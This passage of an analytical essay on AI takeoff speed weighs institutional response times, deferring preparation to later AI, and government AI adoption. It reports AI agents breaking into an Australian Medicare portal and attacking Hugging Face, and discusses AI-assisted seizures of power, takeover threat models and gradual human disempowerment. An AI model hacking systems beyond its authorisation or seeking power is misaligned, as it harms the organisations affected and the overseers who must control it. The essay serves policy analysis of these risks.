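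Legislators chose part of this delay. They extended the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Some duties still begin in 2027, but not the audits. The 18 months therefore reflect what legislators found acceptable in 2026, and a more worried legislature could have chosen a shorter period.

### Measured response times

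In December 2020, almost a month after the main trial results for the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine were announced, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider it for emergency use. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay may have come from a rule requiring the agency to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The rule could explain only about half of the delay, and staff presumably spent some of the remaining time examining the data. Notice periods also give outside experts time to prepare. Still, the process took weeks even though it was an emergency procedure during a pandemic.

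In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament.

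| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency reports the breach to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
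| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public and announces an investigation | 97 |

*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, from Tom's Hardware, is the source for the report to the Cyber Security Centre. It dates the breach to 18 June, so its count of the days before the email is one higher.

OpenAI accounts for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the incident, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and another 29 to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company explained those 29 days by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The government accounts for the last 14 days. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received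 hoaxes. But the government had not detected the breach on its own, so it could not act until the email came.

OpenAI discovered its own agents' role much faster in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and raised the alarm, whereas nobody did so in Australia, where the breach stayed hidden for weeks.

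At ten times the normal speed, the 97 days in Australia would contain 2.7 years' worth of technical change, and at thirty times, eight years' worth. Legal deadlines for reporting could remove some of the delay. The Illinois Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but only once they have good reason to believe that one has happened. A similar rule in Australia could have shortened the 29 days, though not the 54 before them. It might not have applied, however, since most of the Act's definition of such an incident concerns death, injury or very large losses, and the Medicare breach apparently caused none of these.

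### Institutions under pressure

Governments sometimes take much less time than the durations in the table. SB 315 began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory lending. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, senators replaced the entire text before they passed it on 21 May 2026. The legislature gave its final approval eight days later (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), and the governor signed it within another six weeks.

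However, much of the thinking behind the Act took place before the quick votes. A separate bill with the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, had been before the Senate since February, and the final Act borrowed heavily from laws in California and New York.

In Australia, about five days passed between the news reaching the Prime Minister's office and the public announcement of an investigation. That is fast, but ordering an investigation is easier than deciding what should follow. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

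Larger projects can also go quickly after a disaster. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all come into being within eight months in the compressed century, or less than seven years in reality. That was very fast for international institutions, but if technical change had been ten times faster and they had taken just as long to create, almost seventy years' worth of change would have passed before the last of them existed.

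Sandberg describes the fastest responses as "cached" actions, which people plan in advance so that they can start them at once. Stock exchanges, for example, have circuit breakers that halt trading automatically when the market moves too sharply. Such rules save time because people have already debated what to do. They also need a trigger that detects the right problem, or they will raise false alarms and miss real problems. A fall in share prices is fairly easy to specify, but it would be much harder to write a trigger for an attempted seizure of power, or for the moment when an AI system deserves legal protection.

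These cases weaken the simple form of the argument. If an institution can work three times as fast in an emergency, a threefold acceleration need not leave it further behind. But keeping up with a tenfold acceleration would mean taking a law like the one in Illinois from first bill to signature in 15 days instead of five months, and a thirtyfold acceleration would leave only five days. A government facing one emergency can also put its other work aside, but a takeoff might bring several emergencies at once, and the same few people would have to divide their attention among them.

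### Whether AI advice would speed up deciding

If AI speeds up invention, it might also speed up government. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers could help significantly. They imagine AI diplomats that find agreements rivals would otherwise miss, and AI delegates that share secrets with one another during a negotiation and then forget everything except the deal. Tools like these could shorten treaty negotiations by months. It's unclear how soon governments would have advisers they trusted, and even perfect advice would speed up only part of the work.

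Suppose AI could instantly do half the work in a two-year negotiation, such as drafting texts and comparing offers. The other half would still take a year. If technology were changing ten times faster than normal, ten years' worth of change would happen in that time, instead of the twenty that would happen without AI's help. To cancel out a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to cut the time needed by nine-tenths. This might be possible where officials apply clear rules to routine cases, the kind of government work Sandberg thinks computers can speed up most easily. He expects deliberation about unfamiliar situations to stay on a human timescale, because people first have to work out what kind of problem they face. They also have to wait for information, since an AI adviser can predict a policy's effects but can't observe them before they happen.

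Governments could avoid the delays of human decision-making by letting AI systems decide. Sandberg warns that this could produce opaque government with little legitimacy, and that officials might come to prefer whatever computers can decide quickly over slower work that needs judgement. It also poses a problem for democracies, which spend much of their decision time letting people object. A government that skips this stage decides faster by taking power away from the people it would have consulted.

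AI advice would therefore probably speed up both invention and public decisions, but invention more. It would also help leaders who can act alone more than groups that have to agree. A president choosing how to answer an ultimatum can act as soon as the advice is convincing, whereas a parliament needs a majority and a treaty needs the consent of every government that signs it. During a fast takeoff, this difference could shift decisions towards leaders who can act alone, even if every adviser is honest and nobody sets out to seize power.

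## When preparation can be left to later AI systems

AI advisers may do little to speed up a parliament, but they could still do most of the analysis of what it should decide. If so, people need a reason to study space law or the rights of digital minds today, since AI may soon do the same work better and at almost no cost. Sometimes there is no good reason, and the work should be left to later AI systems.

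### The argument for deferral

The all-or-nothing view assumes that superintelligence will be either misaligned, which would make work on every other challenge worthless, or aligned, in which case people could use it to solve the rest. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens (2025) doubts that the other problems will solve themselves. A LessWrong commenter replied to the essay with almost exactly the all-or-nothing argument.

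Even if the premise about misaligned AI is true, it reduces the value of other work only in proportion to the chance of takeover. If two people agree about everything else, one who puts that chance at 60 per cent should value the work about two fifths as much as one who puts it at 1 per cent (40 ÷ 99). The value is close to zero only for someone almost certain of takeover.

The premise about aligned AI is harder to assess because people use "aligned" in two senses. A reply in the same discussion distinguishes AI that works out what is ethical and acts on it from AI that does what people want. The writer thinks almost everyone in the field is working on the second kind, which is also what alignment means in this report. Such a system solves a problem only if someone who controls it asks for a solution and then acts on it. A general who has just staged a coup, for example, has no reason to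 ask how to restore elections. Dickens makes a similar point when he says that nearly all moral philosophers agree factory farming is wrong, but it continues anyway.

One reader, calebp, objected in March 2026 that if people can solve these problems, AI as capable as people can solve them too. That is probably true, but AI may not become that capable before the deadline, and perhaps no one in power will want its solutions.

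The either-or premise also leaves out the period before superintelligence. AI that can help plot a coup or flood a country with propaganda may exist for months or years before AI that could undo the damage. This gap causes most of the cases in which leaving preparation to later AI fails.

### What can wait

Besides manual searches for new drugs, MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave until later any work on nanotechnology and on technologies that let people reshape their own or others' preferences, for example by making a religious belief almost impossible to give up. They expect both to come late in the acceleration, when powerful AI will already be available. They would still like a few people to learn about these fields now, because developments there could affect other challenges.

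Some philosophy may also be able to wait. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says that a good future probably depends on right answers about consciousness and moral status. But he argues that people don't need those answers, or even a way to find them, before they build advanced AI. In his view, they need to take the next few steps well and avoid permanent mistakes.

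Waiting also frees people for other work. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt expect AI to make some current projects obsolete soon. If a job will take little effort in two years, and nothing depends on it before then, doing it today takes effort away from more urgent problems.

### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse's exceptions fall into three groups. The first consists of challenges that arrive before AI can help with them. They think AI may damage public reasoning before anyone can use AI to manage the damage. People might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not easily restore the balance of power, because it would take orders from the people who had seized control. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because an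 AI needs less ability to take over with powerful humans' help than without it.

Sometimes people can postpone a challenge instead of preparing for it. For example, governments could agree that nobody may send probes to settle other star systems, at least for now or without wide approval. They could then leave the question of how to divide the galaxy until AI can help with it.

In the second group, the chance to influence a challenge comes before the challenge itself. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many countries later build drone armies. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the next could still be in force when companies start mining asteroids. Some agreements to share power are possible only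 while nobody knows who will win, and other preparations have to start early because they take years.

Unlike the others, the remaining group is based on the premise that AI will do most of the work. Early effort can still change when that help arrives, what it is like and who has it. Someone convinced that preparation can be left to later AI systems therefore has the most reason to care about this group.

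The kind of help AI systems give depends partly on the model specification, a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Developers could build an adviser that flatters a president, or one that questions her assumptions and refuses to help her entrench herself. They also have to settle hard cases in advance. For example, if they tell a system to obey both the US Constitution and the President, they need to decide how sure it must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Otherwise, they may first learn how the system handles such an order during a crisis.

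Access to superintelligent advisers matters for similar reasons. If only the heads of a few companies have it, nobody else will be able to check what they do with the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse want wide access, with limits on dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons.

The table applies these points to each challenge. Most timing entries follow MacAskill and Moorhouse, but the last column is an inference from how deadlines interact with help from AI.

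| Challenge | When it arises | When AI could help | What closes early | Does a faster takeoff strengthen the case for early work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted seizure of power | During takeoff, perhaps well before superintelligence | Before an attempt, if AI systems refuse to take part; hardly at all after a successful one | Broad agreement on limits, while nobody knows who would gain from breaking them | Yes, strongly: opponents have less time to notice and organise |
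| Destructive technologies | Some before takeoff, more during it | Early for designing defences, later for building them | Time to install lamps that disinfect indoor air and to stockpile protective equipment | Yes for physical defences, less for research that AI can do |
| Damage to collective reasoning | Before takeoff | At about the same time, since AI can also check claims | The chance to build trust in reliable AI before people become suspicious of all of it | Yes: trust depends on a track record |
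| Digital minds | Perhaps before anyone can tell which systems are sentient | Once AI does good philosophy and people can recognise it | The first laws, and companies' habits in training their systems | Yes for provisional rules, less for explaining consciousness |
| Space resources | Late in takeoff or after it | Probably before most of the claims | The agreements expected around 2027, and later the first claims | Somewhat: claims would follow sooner |
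| Lock-in of values | When rulers can replace human supporters with loyal AI | Before lock-in, if the rulers want help | Almost everything, once lock-in happens | Yes, for safeguards that keep decisions reversible |
| Nanotechnology and preference-shaping | Late in takeoff | Well beforehand | Little | Hardly: a few experts may be enough |

Most of the challenges include some work that can wait for later AI systems and some that can't. In space governance, a fair formula for dividing resources can probably wait, but a temporary ban on seizing them can't. For digital minds, a full theory of consciousness may be decades away without AI's help, but a company can decide this year to stop training its systems to deny being sentient. "Work on digital minds" is therefore too broad a category to use when deciding what to defer.

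Damage to public reasoning is an unusual challenge because AI's ability to persuade people can either cause it or help prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted for a couple of months. A similar system could presumably argue for a conspiracy theory. Which use has more influence depends largely on what people choose to consult and believe, and AI research alone can't speed up those choices very much.

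### How speed changes the amount of usable help

In a slow takeoff, people spend years with AI systems that are very capable but not yet far more capable than they are. Officials can give such a system small jobs, compare its forecasts with what happens, and find out where it fails. By the time a decision is urgent, they have some idea which advice to trust. A fast takeoff may produce far more AI work in total, but it leaves much less time to check that work or change how an office operates. Officials may then have many excellent reports but no basis for choosing between them.

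For this reason, the important quantity is usable AI labour rather than everything AI produces. A simple version is:

*usable AI labour = AI researchers that people trust and use on the problem × years left before the deadline*

Years of AI research count only from when people start using the AI. Suppose experts do 100 researcher-years of work on a challenge now. In a slow takeoff, the deadline comes three years after it begins. Officials spend the first year testing and adopting AI, then use the equivalent of 5,000 human researchers for the remaining two. That adds 10,000 researcher-years, so the early work makes up 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1 per cent of the total.

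In a fast takeoff, the deadline might be only six months away. AI companies may be running far more AI researchers than before, but if officials have approved only a small pilot, equivalent to 100 human researchers, it would produce just 50 researcher-years of work by the deadline. The 100 researcher-years of early work would then make up two thirds of the total.

These figures are illustrative, and a fast takeoff could produce more help than they suggest. If the 100 AI researchers in the pilot each thought 30 times as fast as a person and officials could use everything they produced, they would do 1,500 researcher-years of work in the six months. The early share would then fall to about 6 per cent. Whether a fast takeoff makes early work more valuable therefore depends on whether people can check and use AI research as fast as AI produces it. They probably can when the research is a mathematical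 proof that a computer can verify, but probably can't when it is advice on which army officers to trust.

A given share of the work can also produce a larger or smaller share of the value, depending on how much less each extra year of research adds as the total grows. The table compares three assumptions about these diminishing returns. The units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

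| How value grows with total work | Gain from the early work if 10,000 AI researcher-years follow | Gain if 50 follow | Second gain compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (no diminishing returns) | 100 | 100 | the same |
| With the square root | 0.5 | 5.2 | 10 times |
| With the logarithm | 0.01 | 1.1 | 110 times |

On the logarithmic assumption, each doubling of the total adds the same value, and a small contribution is worth roughly its share of the whole, so the shares of 1 per cent and two thirds are a fair guide. If returns don't diminish, later AI work doesn't reduce the value of early work, and the shares are irrelevant. Real problems may fit none of the rows. A draft treaty with half its clauses missing could be useless, and then the early work matters only if the draft would not become usable without it.

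The example also treats a year of human research and a year of AI research as interchangeable, whatever order they come in. But some early work makes later work more productive. Suppose the experts spend their 100 researcher-years collecting data and framing questions, and this makes each later AI researcher 2 per cent more useful. If 10,000 AI researcher-years follow, the improvement adds the equivalent of another 200, twice what the experts would have contributed by working on the problem directly. If only 50 follow, it adds the equivalent of one. This kind of preparation therefore makes more sense than direct work for people who expect plenty of usable AI labour, but not for those who expect very little.

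### Work that brings AI help forward

Market demand will produce many useful AI applications soon after they become possible, so early work can't bring them forward by decades. Forethought's paper on AI tools suggests that early work may bring a tool forward by only weeks or months where companies already expect large profits. It could save many months or even years on tools that few customers would pay for, such as a system that checks whether countries are keeping to a treaty. When AI is improving quickly, it can become much more capable in a few months, so having a defence that much sooner can mean having it before the danger it is meant to prevent.

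Collecting data is the most obvious way to start preparing. To train AI that warns leaders about bad decisions, people could collect records of past mistakes. To help AI take over a field of research, they could save the working notes and conversations that scholars usually throw away after publishing. Some data collection has to start early, however good AI becomes. One reader of an essay on long-term research gave the example of ageing, where researchers have to follow the same people for years. AI can analyse the measurements quickly, but someone has to start taking them long before.

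Good questions and ways of marking the answers also help, because a developer can train a system much more easily on a task with a clear score. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that people who want better automated negotiators should create tests of negotiation. Others could write scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or split a job into steps. A new model might make this scaffolding obsolete within months, but it would still be worth writing if those months were critical.

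As AI takes over research, how computing power is allocated will increasingly determine which fields advance. A government or charity could ask AI companies now to reserve some of it for public problems, before demand from other projects becomes overwhelming. The rest of the work has little to do with AI itself. Tools need interfaces that busy people can understand, and some users will need strong privacy protection before they can use the tools.

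Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already make such applications a focus, and that the right share could later exceed half. These figures are judgements rather than results from a model. They fit the arithmetic above if a large amount of usable AI labour will become available. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also point out that people can usually build a helpful tool without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require wide agreement.

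Work on AI applications could speed up AI in general and bring takeoff closer. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) responds that some tools, such as automated negotiators, are peripheral to AI progress. This is less reassuring for tools that automate research, because a method for automating one science may also work for AI research. The tools themselves could also do harm. Software that helps countries cooperate could help a small group coordinate a seizure of power, and technology for making binding commitments could lock humanity into a choice it later regrets.

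#### Unfinished research as a set of instructions

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov defends alignment research that people have no hope of finishing before takeoff, especially abstract theory that might need decades of human effort. He argues that any progress adds to the research directions that people understand well enough to hand over to AI. An incomplete research agenda can then serve as a prompt. Without one, people have to rely much more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

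The same reasoning could apply to the rights of digital minds or the governance of space. A paper that explains what is wrong with each of ten possible voting systems for beings that can copy themselves would give later AI systems a better starting point than a request to "solve digital democracy".

Readers objected that someone has to choose to give the agenda to AI, and that company leaders who don't respect it may never spend computing power on it. Another reader replied that outsiders can use publicly available models. A further reply was that companies might stop selling their best models, or keep most of their computing power for their own research. If AI progress were accelerating rapidly, getting access 90 days late could then be like having GPT-2 when the company has GPT-4.

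The strongest practical objection is that researchers doing long-term theory could instead be working on today's systems or on policy. One reader guessed that, for this reason, short timelines make long-term theory about ten times less useful. The guess isn't based on a calculation, but the tradeoff is real. The same reader warned that a mistaken agenda might lead AI in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their unfinished work will matter.

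Finding someone to use the agenda is an especially serious problem for non-alignment challenges. Dickens thinks AI companies mostly ignore these challenges, apart from what he calls a weak effort at Anthropic on topics such as AI welfare. An unfinished agenda therefore needs a university, ministry or foundation that has access to strong models and intends to continue the work. The agenda should also record why its authors rejected the alternatives, so that AI can question their choices as well as build on them.

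### Whether AI will be late to philosophy

Digital minds, lock-in and the use of space all raise questions that philosophers disagree about. Dickens argues that AI will probably be worse at philosophy than at AI research. If so, AI could automate its own improvement, and takeoff could finish, before any system gave reliable advice on what to do with the result.

Dickens's reason is that developers don't know how to train AI to do good philosophy. They can test whether a new algorithm runs faster, but nobody can test which beings deserve moral concern. Experts can tell that Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but Dickens doubts they can tell whether Kant is better than Hume. He thinks the problems ahead require better work than either produced.

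In calebp's view, very powerful AI will almost by definition be better than today's humans at philosophy, even if it is better still at tasks that are easier to grade. He thinks people who had aligned superintelligence would probably be able to get good philosophy out of it. But he does worry about the period before superintelligence, when the order in which AI gains abilities matters more.

Carlsmith takes a position between them. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy by default, although he notes that getting this ability earlier could be important. He thinks it will be harder to make sure that AI uses the ability as people would want. There may be no single correct way to extend a moral concept to an unfamiliar case. Two systems could both reason very well and still extend "honesty" in different ways, only one of which people would endorse after reflection.

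He agrees with Dickens that evaluation is a special problem. Researchers can check a forecasting method on questions that resolve next month, but they have no equivalent way to check a method in ethics. He also distinguishes issues by urgency. People might postpone decisions about settling space until they have AI suited to the task, but they can't postpone dealing with manipulation, because the AI systems they consult about every other issue will be in a position to manipulate them. Telling manipulation from legitimate persuasion is also partly a philosophical question.

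A critical comment on Carlsmith's essay warns that AI might surpass people in most fields while its philosophy remained poor or distorted, and that by then it could be too late to stop. The commenter sees a narrow way out, in which the AI systems recognise this weakness in themselves and understand why it is a reason to pause.

The dispute in this exchange is about whether superintelligence will do good philosophy before people have to make permanent decisions, and whether people will be able to recognise it. Nobody denies that it could do good philosophy eventually. A slow takeoff helps with both problems, since philosophers would have years to argue with successive systems. In a fast takeoff, even excellent philosophical work by AI might be of little use, because readers could not tell it from clever nonsense.

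This weakens the case for deferral, but it doesn't show that human research would solve the problems. Dickens thinks ordinary research won't solve them within a decade. He notes that comparable philosophical questions have seen very little progress in 300 years, and he prefers to pause AI development. Without a pause, the most useful early philosophical work is probably to identify which decisions can stay reversible and suggest provisional rules for those that can't, such as avoiding treatment that would be cruel if an AI system turned out to be sentient.

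### How ready governments are to use AI

Governments will have to act on many of these challenges, so their use of AI today is some evidence of how much help from later AI systems they could make use of. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond to serious dangers from AI. Government use of AI is growing rapidly from a low base, according to the latest figures.

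US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). That was 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Among the uses with a reported stage of development, nearly 60 per cent were pilots or at an earlier stage. Five large agencies accounted for over half the total, while the 11 small agencies that took part reported only 60 uses combined.

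These counts are rough. Agencies report their own uses, and clearer instructions probably account for some of the growth. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* describes the increase in 2025 as more than a doubling, which doesn't match Brookings' figure. The counts also give a tool that transcribes meetings the same weight as one that helps decide who receives benefits.

AI agents that carry out whole tasks on their own would be the most useful systems in a takeoff. In a survey cited by ExecutiveGov, 53 per cent of federal technology executives said they were exploring or piloting such agents, and 15 per cent said they had introduced them. ServiceNow, a software company, sponsored the survey, and technology executives are probably more enthusiastic about agents than their colleagues are.

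Giving employees an AI tool also doesn't ensure that they use it. According to FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor*, the US State Department put its chatbot, StateChat, on an employee homepage, and someone still asked whether they were allowed to use it. The training organisation InnovateUS found that 51 per cent of the public employees who took its introductory course had never tried generative AI. Of these non-users, 19 per cent were unsure whether their workplace permitted it and 23 per cent did not know how to use it (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The figures probably exaggerate the problem, because people who sign up for a beginners' course are likely to have less experience than other staff.

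Agency staff who do use AI may not gain much yet. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves users about two hours a week, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Look Beyond AI Pilots to Build Mission-Ready Capabilities*. That is 5 per cent of a 40-hour week. Better models will save more time, but only if agencies can get them.

Brookings describes several obstacles that better models won't remove. Agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. A pilot may be obsolete before it reaches the whole agency. Staff also lack technical skills, and many are reluctant to take risks without a supportive manager. If takeoff is early and fast, a single budget cycle could last longer than the period when advice would be useful.

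Outside groups could build tools in advance and hand them over in an emergency, but a reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* pointed out that the government would still have to go through the usual approvals, procurement and training during the crisis. Dealing with those steps early takes fewer resources than building the tools and may be worth more. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments revise or waive the rules that keep the best models away from officials in sensitive jobs, agree confidentiality terms with AI companies and begin training staff now.

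Faster AI adoption has a serious drawback in the parts of government that use force. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that AI could weaken already weak checks on the military, intelligence agencies and police, partly by replacing officials who might refuse or delay an unlawful order. Giving a president more usable AI labour could therefore make it easier to seize power, even while it helps the government handle pandemics or treaties. Courts, legislatures and auditors need AI labour at least as much as the executive does, and rules for automated soldiers and police should be in place before those systems are deployed.

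## What a slower takeoff gives society, and what it does not

A slower takeoff leaves more time to put usable AI labour to work. It also has two benefits that don't depend on help from AI: problems can appear in mild forms before dangerous ones, and the mild forms attract many people who took no interest before. If both effects are strong, someone who starts work today adds little that others would not have done in time.

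### Who does the work

Buck Shlegeris (2022) argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that takeoff speed affects who does alignment research. In his view, the danger of AI takeover never becomes much more obvious in a fast takeoff than it was in 2022, so the people who already worry about it do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same faults before more powerful ones do. Companies have their own reasons to fix products that misbehave, so industry does much of the work.

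Shlegeris thinks this changes an early researcher's job. In a fast takeoff, the job resembles ordinary science, where someone tries to solve a technical problem that needs solving. In a slow takeoff, early researchers are collaborating with a much larger group who will later build powerful systems and may be careless about some of the dangers. To choose a project, early researchers have to predict what will be obvious to whom, and when, and then work on whatever is left.

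One of Shlegeris's examples is using existing AI systems to help people judge the answers of newer ones. He once thought nobody outside the field would have come up with such methods. He later came to think that any company would try the simple versions, because its staff would already be used to asking AI questions. On this view, the early researchers' real contribution was working out how far the methods could go. He was unsure whether companies would ever push them that far.

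Shlegeris wrote only about alignment, but the argument also applies to other AI challenges. Suppose a few lawyers are studying how AI could help a president ignore the courts. In a fast takeoff, they may be almost the only people who are prepared. In a slow one, a state governor might first use AI to get around an uncooperative official, and after the scandal hundreds of judges, journalists and civil servants would start working on the problem. The lawyers would then matter mainly through their influence on these newcomers, for example if a legislature adopted a bill the lawyers had already drafted.

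The extension is weaker than the original argument in one respect. Alignment overlaps with product quality, since customers want AI that does what they ask, but a company has much less commercial reason to build AI that refuses unlawful orders from its own chief executive. Industry will therefore supply fewer newcomers to work on this kind of problem, and most will have to come from governments, universities and charities. Early specialists probably keep more of their value here than in alignment, though less than they would in a fast takeoff.

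Mild problems also give researchers something to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have done so little with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and considers today's models far more informative. Some non-alignment challenges are also hard to study before the relevant systems exist. Nobody could observe how officials behave with a persuasive AI adviser until there were such advisers, though a constitutional lawyer could look for gaps in emergency powers at any time.

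### Where warnings help most

Forethought expects a slower takeoff to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophes such as pandemics and great-power wars first, followed by concentration of power, damage to public reasoning, and finally the corruption of human values. This ranking is a judgement, but there are plausible reasons for it.

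After a small outbreak of an engineered pathogen, even hostile governments would want better ways to detect the next one, because hardly anyone gains from an engineered pandemic. Some people do gain from a seizure of power. If a minister gets caught using AI to spy on opponents, the public learns what to guard against, but other ministers learn how to avoid getting caught. When public reasoning deteriorates, people may not agree that they have had a warning, because each side thinks the other has fallen for propaganda. Corrupted values are even harder to notice, since the people whose values have changed will usually approve of the change.

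A slow takeoff is likely to draw many more people into work on pandemics than into work on the corruption of values. That doesn't make values the better choice for someone deciding what to work on, because the lack of agreement that keeps newcomers away will also make it harder for an early specialist to get anything adopted.

Digital minds probably belong near the bottom of Forethought's list, which omits them. They can't vote or sue, and nearly everyone else would benefit from their unpaid work. The warnings are also ambiguous. If an AI system says it is in pain, its developer can reply that it is imitating human writing, and nobody can yet prove otherwise. Extra years could even make digital minds worse off, because industries might come to depend on owning such systems before anyone could tell which were sentient.

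More attention would not necessarily help early specialists either, because the people who join them later may not share their aims. In December 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that the Center for AI Safety had called for developers to "neutralize" AI systems so that nobody would have grounds to claim they deserved rights. Mowshowitz strongly opposes the idea and says many others reacted badly to it. Someone who thinks AI systems may have interests would see the idea's supporters as newcomers working against that cause, while someone who thinks AI rights are dangerous would welcome their help.

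Starting work on digital minds early may be worth a good deal even if takeoff is slow. Forethought points out that many people who worry about AI now work at or with the leading companies, so niche concerns such as digital sentience have a better chance of being heard. It expects this influence to decline as the field becomes more crowded and governments take more control.

### Why more time may not be enough

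A gradual change may never look like an emergency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalled how hard it had been to persuade policymakers who judged AI by what it could do at the time and saw it as the latest consumer app. People may get used to each new model before a slightly more worrying one replaces it, and a mild incident may even reassure them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Amodei warned that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

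Amodei himself gave the attack as one of two reasons for deciding that AI companies should slow down. The other was how much AI was speeding up its own development. Mild incidents can therefore change minds, at least when they are as easy to picture as a break-in. A slower harm, such as a ministry's growing reliance on one company's advice, might never produce an incident. People could agree in advance on measurements that would trigger a response, but they would have to choose them before they knew what the harm would look like.

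#### Gradual loss of human influence

Even if people notice what is happening, competition may stop them from acting on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after the people who used to fill them. Each replacement can be sensible, since a company that keeps its human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI. Humanity could lose most of its influence this way without a coup or a sudden AI takeover.

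The essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* starts from generous assumptions: superintelligence is somewhat nice, people get to run many informative experiments, and defensive technology works well at first. It also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority controls the world. In this scenario, digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and eventually at least one lineage tries to grab as many resources as it can and passes the habit on to its descendants. This matters little while the solar system has resources to spare, but once those run out, the lineages that grab the most displace the rest. The essay guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years of a smooth takeoff, and regards 80 as very unrealistic.

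This is a guess with a proposed mechanism, and the essay acknowledges that it is very uncertain. The essay accepts that intelligent beings could probably foresee the problem and agree to prevent it if they act early. Digital minds might experience hundreds or thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, so after a short delay the strongest of them might no longer care about anything worth protecting.

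The economist Robin Hanson, whose arguments the essay draws on, objects to trying to stop every aggressive lineage forever. Someone would need extreme and lasting power to do it, and might use that power to prevent good changes too. The protection would itself be a form of lock-in, as the term is used here. One reader of the essay preferred to muddle through, arguing that planning for situations nobody can yet foresee may make things harder. The reader compared such planning to someone in 1712 seeing the first industrial steam engines and trying to ensure that everything they led to would go well.

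The reply about steam engines is a persuasive warning against grand designs, but people did eventually pass factory laws. They could do so because factory owners still needed workers and politicians needed votes. Kulveit and his co-authors expect that kind of bargaining power to disappear. A slow takeoff leaves more years in which people still have it, but the extra time is useful only if they use some of it to protect their influence by law.

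#### More actors and a longer risky period

A slower takeoff also gives dangerous capabilities more time to spread. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. In a six-month takeoff, a follower seven months behind would finish with models from before the takeoff began. In a three-year takeoff, the same follower would finish with the capabilities the leaders had developed in the first 29 months. Some of those capabilities might be useful for making weapons, and small groups could get them too if developers released the models openly.

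Forethought weakly expects the wider spread of AI to do more good than harm, since the same systems can strengthen defences against disease or help governments make decisions. The balance probably differs between challenges. If many countries and companies have powerful AI, any one of them will find it harder to take control of the rest. But it takes only one group to make a bioweapon, so every additional group that can make one adds to the danger.

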